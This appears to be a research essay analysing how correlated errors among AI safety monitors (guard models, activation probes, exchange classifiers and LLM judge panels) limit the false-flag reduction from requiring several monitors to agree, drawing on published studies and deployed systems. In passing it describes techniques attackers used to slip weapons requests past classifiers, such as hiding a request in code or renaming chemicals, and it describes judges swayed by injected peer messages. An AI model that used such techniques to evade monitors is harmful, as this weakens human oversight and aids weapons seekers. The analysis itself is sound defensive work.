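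Ali then compared 24 models on 500 questions. The largest pattern beyond overall skill came from models preferring certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the options in all four positions. This left a marginal excess of shared errors, associated mainly with near-duplicate models such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini.

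This is a good reason to distrust claims that two models share a gap in their knowledge, but a weaker reason to expect an AND rule to work well, because Ali's method sets aside how hard each question is for models in general. If two detectors flag the ricin question only because it is hard for nearly every detector, the student still gets a false flag.

Models' preferences for certain answer letters don't explain all their shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, allowing for each model's letter preferences. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. Some of the questions may have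 wrong answer keys, in which case correct answers that two models had in common would be counted as shared errors.

The most encouraging figures come from *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), in which five language models searched computer records for traces of an attack, a task closer to monitoring. With the records in one format, 350 distinct false positives were each flagged by only one or two models, and 19 by four or more. Requiring four models to agree would have removed most of the errors. But 19 is probably still far more than models with independent errors would share, because such records contain many entries and each model flags few of them.

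### Separate data or separate networks

Studies of existing models can't isolate the effect of training data, because models from different companies differ in nearly everything. An experiment could isolate it by training networks of the same type on separate data, training networks of different types on the same data, and comparing how much the errors overlap within each group. Researchers have run versions of both kinds of training, mostly on images.

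In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured the rate at which all models fail on the same person, divided by the product of their failure rates. This is very close to the measure needed to evaluate an AND rule. They trained simple models on credit and census records, giving the models either the same people's records or records of different people from the same collection. Sharing records generally led to more joint failures, although the models' individual error rates were almost the same either way. But in some runs the models with separate records failed together just as often, and the gap closed as the training sets grew. The models were also predicting different things, such as whether a person had a job and whether they had health insurance, so they are only a rough proxy for two detectors looking for the same harm.

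Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed together more than models built on CLIP, a large image model. The researchers suggest that CLIP's broad training kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. Among models with a common base, simple classifiers on top of its unchanged features failed together more than models whose training had adjusted the whole network. Two probes on the same activations are also simple classifiers on shared features, so they may tend to fail together too.

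Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image networks of the same design in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021). In some pairs, both networks learned from the same images but differed in the order of the images or in their random starting point. In others, each network learned from a separate half of a collection. In both cases, the two networks disagreed on roughly as many test images as each got wrong.

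That is enough to work out a minimum for the overlap. Let each network have error rate ε, and let the two disagree on a share D of images. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so if both are wrong on a share p₁₂,

2(ε − p₁₂) ≤ D, and therefore p₁₂ ≥ ε − D/2

When the two networks trained on separate halves of the data, their disagreement rate was typically 1 to 1.11 times their error rate, so at least 44% to 50% of each network's errors were on images the other also got wrong. When they trained on the same images, that minimum was 50% to 62%. An AND rule could therefore have cut these errors at most 2.3-fold with separate data and twofold with shared data, so separate data seems to have helped only a little.

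Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found even less benefit. They started with one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and usually changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the random start or the training images. The consistency between the two networks' errors stayed at about 0.7 whatever they changed. Their measure equals φ when two networks are equally accurate, as these nearly were. Since each network was wrong on about 31% of test images, this consistency means both would be wrong on about 25%, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

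Much of this agreement came from the images. The 13 networks were unanimously right on about 48% of the test images and unanimously wrong on about 14%. When the researchers removed the images that nearly every network got right or wrong, many pairs of quite different networks made almost independent errors on the rest. This split between easy and hard images is an extreme form of the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Volunteers shown one easy and one hard image could tell which was which 81% of the time, so reviewers might be able to predict some of the harmless prompts that will set off every detector.

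Two other studies found that training data strongly affects how much models' errors overlap. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image models with a standard one. A new random start changed the errors least, and new settings, a new architecture and a new training objective changed them progressively more. Models trained on a different dataset shared the fewest errors with the standard model, though many of them also had a different objective. One model trained on captioned images from the web was better at man-made objects, while the standard model was better at nature, which is the kind of difference Littlewood and Miller hoped separate methods would produce.

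*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compares the effect of changing a network's training data with that of changing its design. Two networks of the same type, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in the photographs, made less similar errors than two networks of different types that were both trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that networks trained on similar data exploit the same shortcuts, whatever their design.

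These results conflict less than they seem to. Jiang, Meding and their colleagues divided up one collection, so both parts had the same kinds of image, labelling process and shortcuts, just as detectors would learn the same lesson about "kill" from either half of the developer's prompts. The studies that found a large effect used images from another source or removed a shortcut. Older work on bagging, which trains each member of a group on a random sample of one dataset, is consistent with this explanation. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a finding that groups of neural networks trained this way were no more accurate than one network trained on the whole dataset.

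These experiments counted errors of every kind and did not measure an AND rule's false flags. Their error rates were often 20% or more, while a monitor's detectors might flag 1% of harmless inputs. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for guard models or probes.

A developer could test this with a small experiment. It would train one guard model on half of a labelled set, a second on the same half with a new random seed, a third on the other half, and a fourth on prompts that another team had collected and labelled under its own policy. The developer could then run the rough independence test described earlier, with 10,000 harmless prompts and thresholds set for 1% false flags, and count how many of the first model's false flags each of the others repeats. That many prompts is enough to tell an overlap of 30% from one of 15%. If guard models behave like image networks, the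 second and third models will repeat about as many of the first model's false flags as each other, and the fourth will repeat noticeably fewer.

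## False flags measured in pairs and panels of AI monitors

The nearest thing to that experiment in print is a table in the appendix of Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne set seven detectors to flag 1% each of the same 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. For every pair, the table gives the share of harmless prompts that at least one of the two flags. Karne was interested in the OR rule and doesn't report how often both detectors flag the same prompt, but that follows by subtraction:

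AND rate = 1% + 1% − OR rate

For example, at least one of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard flags 1.8% of harmless prompts, which implies that both flag the same harmless prompt about 0.2% of the time. Requiring them to agree cuts false flags about fivefold, compared with a hundredfold if their errors were independent.

### Seven detectors, 21 pairs

Four of the detectors are guard models that read only the prompt: WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The last is a larger OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. The other three detectors read the activations of the model they protect, Google's Gemma 4 31B. The linear probe reads the last token of the request, and the attention probe learns which tokens to weigh most. Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

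This table gives the AND rate for each pair, calculated from Karne's OR rates, as a percentage of harmless prompts.

| | Linear probe | Attention probe | Latent Guard | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Linear probe | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention probe | | | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Latent Guard | | | | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
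| Qwen3Guard | | | | | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | | | | | | 0.3 |

Karne rounds the OR rates to a tenth of a percentage point, which matters a lot when the AND rate is only a few tenths of a point. An OR rate reported as 1.8% could be anything from 1.75% to 1.85%. The next table shows the φ calculated from each range with the joint-rate formula.

| OR rate | AND rate | Cut in false flags | φ | Pairs |
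|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0.05% to 0.15% | 7-fold to 20-fold | 0.04 to 0.14 | 2 |
| 1.8% | 0.15% to 0.25% | 4-fold to 7-fold | 0.14 to 0.24 | 9 |
| 1.7% | 0.25% to 0.35% | 3-fold to 4-fold | 0.24 to 0.34 | 6 |
| 1.6% | 0.35% to 0.45% | 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold | 0.34 to 0.44 | 3 |
| 1.5% | 0.45% to 0.55% | 1.8-fold to 2.2-fold | 0.44 to 0.55 | 1 |

An independent pair would have an OR rate of 1.99%, which rounds to 2.0%, and none of the 21 pairs reaches it. The average AND rate is about 0.26%, so requiring agreement cuts false flags a little under fourfold. On the million inputs in the first section, that would leave about 2,600 false flags, compared with 9,999 from one detector and 100 from an independent pair.

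An AND rate of 0.2% is only about 20 prompts, so chance alone could put the true cut for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard anywhere from threefold to eightfold. The subtraction also assumes that each detector flags exactly 1% of the harmless prompts. This is least certain for gpt-oss-safeguard, whose scores are so close to 1 that its threshold is within a hundred-millionth of 1. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts on harmful requests changed from one run to the next, and Karne took the majority of three runs. If it flagged 0.9% of the harmless prompts instead, it and WildGuard would both flag only 0.1%. But the 15 pairs without gpt-oss-safeguard have an average AND rate of 0.27%, so the overall result doesn't depend on it.

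Some of the shared flags may also be correct. Karne dropped conversations that WildChat marks as toxic, but that filter probably missed some harmful prompts. If ten of the 10,000 prompts were harmful and both WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged all ten, requiring the two to agree would actually cut false flags about ninefold.

### Shared data or shared activations?

Four of the seven detectors use WildGuardMix, WildGuard's training set. The two probes learned from 3,000 of its prompts, and Latent Guard takes its 200 reference prompts from it. The six pairs among these four detectors have an average AND rate of 0.30%, against 0.25% for the other 15. That looks like a small penalty for sharing data, but it disappears when the pairs are grouped by what they read:

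| Pair | Known to share WildGuardMix | Pairs | Average AND rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and a detector that reads activations | Yes | 3 | 0.20% |
| Another guard model and a detector that reads activations | No | 9 | 0.22% |
| Two guard models | No | 6 | 0.28% |
| Two detectors that read activations | Yes | 3 | 0.40% |

WildGuard was trained on the same collection as the probes and Latent Guard, but it shares no more false flags with them than the other guard models do. The high overlap is among the three detectors that read Gemma's activations. Those three also share training data, so these figures can't separate the effect of shared activations from that of shared data, but the first two rows suggest that the activations matter more.

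This is weak evidence that shared data is harmless. The probes used only a small part of WildGuardMix, and three pairs are very few when each rate is uncertain by 0.05 points. The comparison group may also include detectors with shared training data. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard overlap the most, at 0.5%, and Qwen3Guard's training data isn't public, so it might include WildGuardMix or something like it.

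A later experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that training data can create the same false flags in two models. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording, together with ordinary harmless prompts. The model learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and its false-flag rate on harmless prompts reworded indirectly rose from 0.6% to 16.1%. Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on the same data, went from 0.5% to 38.3%. When Karne replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless prompts in the same three wordings, the rates fell to 1.1% and 1.3%.

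Karne doesn't report how many of these indirect prompts both models flagged. But even if their errors were independent, both would flag about 6% of the prompts, at least ten times the largest overlap possible before. Karne reset the models' thresholds each time, so both kept falsely flagging about 1% of ordinary prompts. A developer who measured only that rate would have missed the new overlap.

### Blunt wording and joint misses

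Karne mainly studies harmful requests that detectors miss. Claude models rewrote 647 harmful requests so that each existed in all three wordings with the same intent. Gemma answered 12 of them in the blunt wording and 340 in the indirect wording. It refused 344 requests in the blunt wording but answered them in a softer one, and a monitor matters most for these requests.

For this test, Karne tightened both thresholds in each pair until the OR rate was 1%. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two detectors missed more of the same requests, out of 344, than they would have if their misses were independent. The excess was modest. It was largest for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which both missed 203 requests, compared with a predicted 180. This pair also shared the most false flags.

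According to the paper, this happens because the detectors treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the requests when they were worded indirectly and 94% when they were worded bluntly. Karne also measured the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt wording. Adding that change to its activations while it read indirect requests that Gemma answers raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. Using the average change for harmless prompts instead raised the share to 96%.

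The false flags in the first table seem likelier to come from prompts on subjects close to those the detectors are meant to flag, such as violent or sexual fiction, than from alarming words alone. With the same 1% thresholds, WildGuard flagged none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, such as "how do I kill a Python process", and Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4%. Yet both flag the same 0.5% of WildChat. A bluntly worded harmless prompt could still set off several detectors if bluntness raises a score whatever the subject.

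### Agreement or a stricter threshold

The same counts allow a rough comparison between requiring agreement and making one detector stricter. At their 1% thresholds, WildGuard misses 177 of the 344 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard misses 153, and both miss 108. Requiring both to flag a request would therefore miss about 177 + 153 − 108 = 222, with a false-flag rate of about 0.2%.

WildGuard alone misses 221 when its threshold allows 0.5% false flags and 298 when it allows 0.1%. The pair therefore catches about as much as WildGuard alone does at 0.5%, with less than half the false flags. gpt-oss-safeguard alone does worse than WildGuard at both settings, so for this pair, requiring both to agree is a better way to reach 0.2% false flags than making either one's threshold stricter.

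WildGuard and Qwen3Guard give the opposite result. At a false-flag rate of 0.5%, their AND rule would miss about 256 requests, while WildGuard alone misses 221. Adding Qwen3Guard therefore makes the monitor worse, as well as slower and more expensive. Both calculations cover the requests that are hardest for these detectors, and the pairs would lose far fewer detections on bluntly worded ones.

Karne also tested averaging the detectors' scores, after converting each score to its rank among the harmless prompts. With false flags held at 1%, averaging WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 133 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. This was the only one of the 21 pairs whose average beat the best single detector. Llama Guard 3 worsened every pair it was in because it ranked these requests poorly.

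### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured overlap on harmless prompts, but for a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. They counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or Vicuna refused it. They then compared the share of prompts that at least one safeguard refused with the share expected if the safeguards refused independently.

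| Harmless prompts | Refused with at least one safeguard | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from JailbreakBench | 60% | 81% |
| 400 from OR-Bench | 90% | 97% |

A smaller union means more overlap among the safeguards' refusals, but some of that overlap comes from Vicuna itself. Vicuna refuses 8% of the JailbreakBench prompts with no safeguard, and those refusals count toward all seven safeguards. Setting them aside and treating the remaining refusals as independent gives a predicted union of about 68%. The same adjustment for OR-Bench, where Vicuna refuses 16% with no safeguard, gives about 92%. The measured JailbreakBench union of 60% has a confidence interval from 50% to 69%, which includes the prediction, so there is little sign that the safeguards make the same errors apart from Vicuna's own refusals.

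A probe on Vicuna's middle layer blocks 26 of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts. Vicuna itself refuses eight, but the total stopped by either is still 26, so the probe must have blocked all eight. Chance would predict an overlap of about two. The larger overlap isn't surprising, because the probe reads the activations from which Vicuna produces its refusals.

A threshold set on one collection of prompts can block a much larger share of another. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the same probe, and a second one on an early layer, to each block 1% of some general instructions. On the JailbreakBench prompts, these probes blocked 26% and 7%. Even if their errors were independent, both would block about 1.8% of the prompts, which is 180 times the 1 in 10,000 expected from their thresholds.

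All seven safeguards running together refused 83% of the JailbreakBench prompts, including 23 that none of them refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what Vicuna reads or how it answers, and together they caused new refusals.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Larger groups of models have their own measure of overlap, the effective number of votes. Suppose k judges have equally variable errors, with variance σ², and any two have the same correlation φ. The average of their errors then has variance

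σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

while n independent judges would have σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The models were wrong 28% to 36% of the time, with an average φ of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same φ could not raise the total above 1/φ, or 2.6. Likewise, requiring two equally good detectors with that φ to agree can cut false flags by at most a factor of 2.6.

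The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best model did better than the panel. Asking the models to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, raising φ to 0.46.

An effective number of votes measures how steady an average is, so it doesn't directly give the false-flag rate when all monitors must agree. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while an average judge was wrong on about 325. Counting an error only when all nine make one would cut errors 6.4-fold, which is more than 2.2 independent judges would achieve but far less than the 8,000-fold cut from nine independent judges. On some of those 51 items, the judges gave different wrong answers, which can't happen when the only possible error is a false flag. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, that answer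 was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same company had a φ of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest φ, at 0.60. Ambiguity that people also saw in the items explained little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average φ fell to 0.06.

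Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that pick the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the ten votes worth about 3.5 independent ones.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. At error rates of about 8%, counting only the errors that two judges share would reduce errors by a factor of only about 1.6, compared with roughly 12 for independent judges. The correlation among the leading models hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found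 each item.

The average correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. A small model would therefore repeat about 43% of the leading model's errors. Requiring the two to agree would cut errors 2.3-fold, barely better than the twofold cut from a second leading model, and would also reject many of the leading model's correct answers.

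### From hard questions to rare false flags

A φ of 0.39 from Kohli's panel can't reliably predict how much requiring agreement would cut false flags for two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless inputs. It implies a 2.5-fold cut, but the real cut could be much larger or much smaller.

Requiring two detectors to agree would cut false flags more if the models' errors came from scores that follow bell curves. In that case, an error rate of 32% with a φ of 0.39 implies a correlation of about 0.59 between the scores. If two detectors had scores with that correlation and thresholds set for 1% false flags, φ would be only about 0.17, and requiring both to agree would cut false flags 5.5-fold.

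The correlation between two detectors' false flags could be higher in real traffic than on a hard test set, because the test set leaves out the easy inputs. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 30% of a difficult set of harmless prompts. Their errors on that set are independent, so a test on it would give a φ of 0. In real traffic, only one harmless prompt in 30 is that difficult, and neither detector ever flags the rest. Each detector then has a false-flag rate of 1%, and both flag 0.3% of harmless prompts. Their φ on real traffic is 0.29, and requiring both to agree cuts false flags about threefold, instead of the hundredfold expected if their errors were independent across all traffic.

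The choice of items appears to affect the results in Kohli's data. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.7 independent votes, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.30.

Karne's detectors show that the correlation between two detectors' errors can vary greatly with the input. At their 1% thresholds, gpt-oss-safeguard and the attention probe both miss 116 of the 344 softened requests, close to the 115 expected if their errors were independent. But the two jointly flag about 0.3% of harmless prompts, some 30 times the rate expected under independence. Llama Guard 3 and the linear probe show the same pattern, with 252 joint misses, matching the expected number, and about 20 times the expected number of joint false flags. Someone who tested either pair only on hard harmful requests would have wrongly concluded that its errors were independent.

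For detectors set to fire rarely, the 21 pairs are therefore a better guide than the panels. Their average φ is about 0.25.

### Reviewers who see the same message

Two detectors can also err together because of something they read just before deciding. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six small and medium-sized open models whether items from six safety datasets were harmful, then asked again after inserting a message from six invented peers. In one version the peers all abstained, and in another they all gave the wrong answer. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did, a looser rule than requiring all six to agree.

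| False flags on harmless items | Average model | Panel | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Peers call the item harmful | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

With no message from peers, voting reduced false flags 1.7-fold, but they would have fallen 4.2-fold if the models' errors were independent. When the peers called an item harmful, the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets. Six independent models that each flagged this often would also produce a majority nearly every time, so correlation did not cause this last result.

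The close match in the middle row isn't very reassuring either, because two of the six models flagged almost everything once silent peers appeared, which left little room for their errors to vary with the other models' errors.

Requiring all six models to agree would have reduced false flags, but not enough. If the average model flags 87.5% of harmless items, then an average of 0.75 of the six models do not flag a given item. At most 75% of the items can therefore have at least one model that does not flag them, so all six must flag at least 25%.

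When a model had judged an item safe and its peers called it harmful, it switched to "harmful" in 75% of cases. It switched to "safe" in only 17% of the reverse cases. In a cascade, a second-stage language model may therefore confirm a flag partly because its prompt mentions that the first stage flagged the input. The risk varies by model. In a smaller test in which every peer called harmless items harmful, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every correct verdict, while GPT-4.1 mini changed 8% to 20%. Leaving the first stage's verdict out of the prompt avoids this risk and has no downside.

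### Attack logs, where errors rarely coincide

The most favorable result for requiring agreement comes from *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, in which five language models searched computer records for traces of an attack. When the models read the records in their original format, they produced 37 distinct false positives. Only one of these came from two models, and none came from three or more.

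Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each raised 13 false positives on the original records, and they shared at most one. Pro found all 13 attacks and Flash found ten. An AND rule requiring both to agree would therefore have removed at least 12 of Pro's 13 false positives but missed three attacks.

Part of the reason is probably that most of the tasks asked for particular entries among tens of thousands, and two models seldom pick the same wrong entry by accident. If two models flagged the same activity but cited different entries, their flags might also have counted as two separate errors. The models were also general-purpose ones following instructions, and had not learned the task from a single set of labelled examples.

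The result did not hold when the same Gemini models read other records in a condensed format. Flash flagged 115 of 145 blocks of harmless activity as malicious, and Pro flagged 116. They must have both flagged at least 86 of the same blocks, so an AND rule would have removed at most 29 of Flash's 115 false positives, or about a quarter.

The researchers examined the 19 false positives that four or more models shared, all of them from the condensed format. In 18, the models' explanations relied heavily on suspicious names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs" or a script called "popup_keys_64bit.bat". Flagging a programmer who wants to kill a process is a similar mistake. Four of the 19 involved activity that a security team might reasonably want to know about, such as switching off system integrity checks, so those flags may not have been mistakes.

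The five models made 75 false positives on scenarios that were available in both formats, and only one of these errors appeared in both. Rewriting the records, without changing what had happened on the computer, was enough to change which scenarios the models wrongly flagged in almost every case.

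## Deployed monitors in which two classifiers must fire

Anthropic reports that a monitor with one classifier refused 0.038% of requests on live traffic, and that its successor, in which two classifiers must fire, refused 0.036%. If the two classifiers' flags had been independent, the successor would have refused about 0.004%.

### Four monitors in turn

The figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, who introduced Constitutional Classifiers++ in January 2026. They built four monitors, one after another, to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

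The researchers first used their own version of the design by Sharma and colleagues, with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a block of code, or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked innocent on its own. The researchers therefore switched to a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they built a cascade of two exchange classifiers and later replaced the first one with a probe.

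| Monitor | Traffic refused | Running cost | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier or answer classifier | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 0.036% | 28 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

Costs are given relative to the first monitor's. An attack counts as serious if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The attackers were outsiders whom Anthropic paid for successful attacks.

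Refusals fell most, from 0.073% to 0.038%, when one classifier with more context replaced two that could each refuse alone. Requiring two exchange classifiers to agree cut refusals by only another 5%.

### Why the first stage removed so few refusals

The cascade's first classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the second. The monitor refuses only if the second classifier also fires. If the second classifier alone would refuse 0.038% of traffic, as the earlier exchange classifier did, then the actual refusal rate of 0.036% implies that the first classifier passed on about 95% of the exchanges the second would refuse. It would have passed on only about 10% of them if the two classifiers' flags were unrelated.

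The two classifiers' flags would then be far from independent. Loevinger's H, which allows for the difference in their rates, would be 0.94 out of a possible 1. The correlation (φ) would be only about 0.055 because it can't exceed 0.058 when the rates are as unequal as 10% and 0.038%.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier testing. A harmless exchange has to look a lot like an attack to set off the strict second stage, so the first stage will usually flag it too. The two classifiers also came from the same training pipeline, which probably made their errors more alike.

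The first stage's loose threshold limits how many false flags agreement can remove, even if the classifiers' scores are only moderately similar. Suppose their scores on harmless traffic follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.7, and the second stage alone would flag 0.038% of that traffic. A first stage that flags 10% of harmless traffic would also flag about 96% of what the second stage falsely flags. If the first stage were as strict as the second, it would flag only about 13% of it, and requiring agreement would cut false flags nearly eightfold.

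A first stage that strict would also stop many attacks from reaching the second stage. When the researchers set each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the smaller first-stage model let through more attacks than the second-stage model did. With the loose threshold, the cascade seems to have lost little. Attackers found 0.0088 serious attacks per thousand attempts, compared with 0.0089 for the single exchange classifier. (These rates rest on five attacks and two attacks, so they could hide a sizeable difference.)

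The first stage mainly saves computation. Running it on all traffic and the second stage on a tenth of traffic takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much computation as running the second stage on everything. The full saving over the earlier exchange classifier was 5.4-fold, but the updated second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold saving by itself.

### How far to trust the comparison

The two refusal rates come from classifiers built on different models. Cunningham and colleagues used Claude Haiku 3.5 for the single exchange classifier and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 for the cascade's second stage. They set each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, but this setting doesn't guarantee equal rates on live traffic. They also set the original pair of prompt and answer classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, yet that pair refused nearly twice as much live traffic as the exchange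 classifier.

If the new second stage would have refused 0.073% of live traffic on its own, the first stage halved the refusals. Anthropic could find out by running the second stage on all traffic for a week and counting the flags the first stage would have prevented.

The refusal rates include correct refusals as well as false flags. Suppose both monitors correctly refused the same share of traffic. The first stage could then have cut false flags tenfold, as independence would predict, only if correct refusals made up about 0.0358% of traffic. More than 99% of the cascade's refusals would have to be correct, which is hard to believe of any monitor looking for something so rare. If half of the cascade's refusals were correct, false flags would have fallen by a tenth, from 0.020% to 0.018% of traffic.

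### A probe and a classifier, averaged

In the final version, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The monitor then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, which are positive when a detector's estimated probability of harm is above 50% and negative when it is below. Suppose the monitor refuses when the final score is above 2. If the probe scores an exchange 6 and the classifier scores it −2, the final score is 3.3 − 0.9 = 2.4, so the monitor refuses, even though the classifier's score alone corresponds to only a 12% chance of harm.

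A low enough probe score prevents a refusal, because the classifier then never runs on the exchange, but a high enough probe score leads to a refusal even if the classifier's score is low. The combination is therefore not a strict AND rule. Averaging the scores can catch more attacks than an AND rule at the same false-flag rate, because it uses each detector's confidence.

The probe also discounts brief spikes in its score, much as a push-button receiver rejects a tone that doesn't last. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens. If one harmless word scores 20 and the 15 tokens around it score −2, the average is about −0.6, and the probe doesn't classify the passage as harmful. In use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens does much the same. The training method also heavily penalises confident harm scores anywhere in a harmless exchange, because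 a single flag is enough to cut off an answer.

The final monitor refused 0.050% of traffic, about 40% more than the cascade of two exchange classifiers. This comparison is rough because the final monitor was tested for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4. The probe may explain part of the difference, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

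Attackers found one serious attack on the final monitor in 198,000 attempts. At the cascade's rate they would have found 1.7 on average, so this is little evidence that the final monitor is more robust. The reduction in running cost is much clearer, with the final monitor costing about an eighth as much as the cascade.

In its announcement, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and calls it an 87% drop. In the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries that the monitor refused. The 87% drop is measured from the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first system. The drop is about 32% if measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of that design.

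### Less alike on attacks

A probe and a classifier are still a promising pair for an AND rule, because their scores may differ more than those of two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two detectors rank the same exchanges by how suspicious they are. The Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with those of the smaller classifier from the cascade.

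This happened even though the probe was trained on the same kind of data. The researchers used about a quarter of the exchanges they had collected for the classifiers and replaced the original labels with scores from another Constitutional Classifier, similar to the detectors the probe was meant to complement. The probe differed from those detectors mainly in reading the protected model's activations instead of the text, and in being a much simpler kind of classifier.

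A lower correlation doesn't by itself mean that the probe has useful information of its own, since a detector with noisier scores would also agree less with the others. But averaging the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. (The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for testing, which flatters every combination a little.)

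These results all come from about 7,000 attempts to extract weapons information, so they are little help in judging whether the probe and the classifier flag the same harmless exchanges. Some of Karne's detector pairs missed harmful requests almost independently but still shared many false flags, and Anthropic's probe and classifier could do the same. Counting how often each flags ordinary traffic, and how often both flag the same exchange, would show whether they do.

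### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

The two detectors can look for different things. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a monitor for biological threats in which a fast first tier flags messages about biology. A second tier, a reasoning model, then assesses whether the flagged content is dangerous enough to block. The monitor checks users' messages, the agent's calls to external tools and its final answers.

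| Tier | What it looks for | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | Messages resembling live traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biological help | Deliberately difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

This is an AND rule, but both tiers can flag a harmless message without both being wrong. When a student asks how viruses enter cells, the topic classifier correctly passes the question to the reasoning monitor. If the reasoning monitor then blocks it, only that monitor has made a mistake. The first tier can remove the second tier's false flags on poetry or tax returns, but it offers almost no protection to people who ask about biology.

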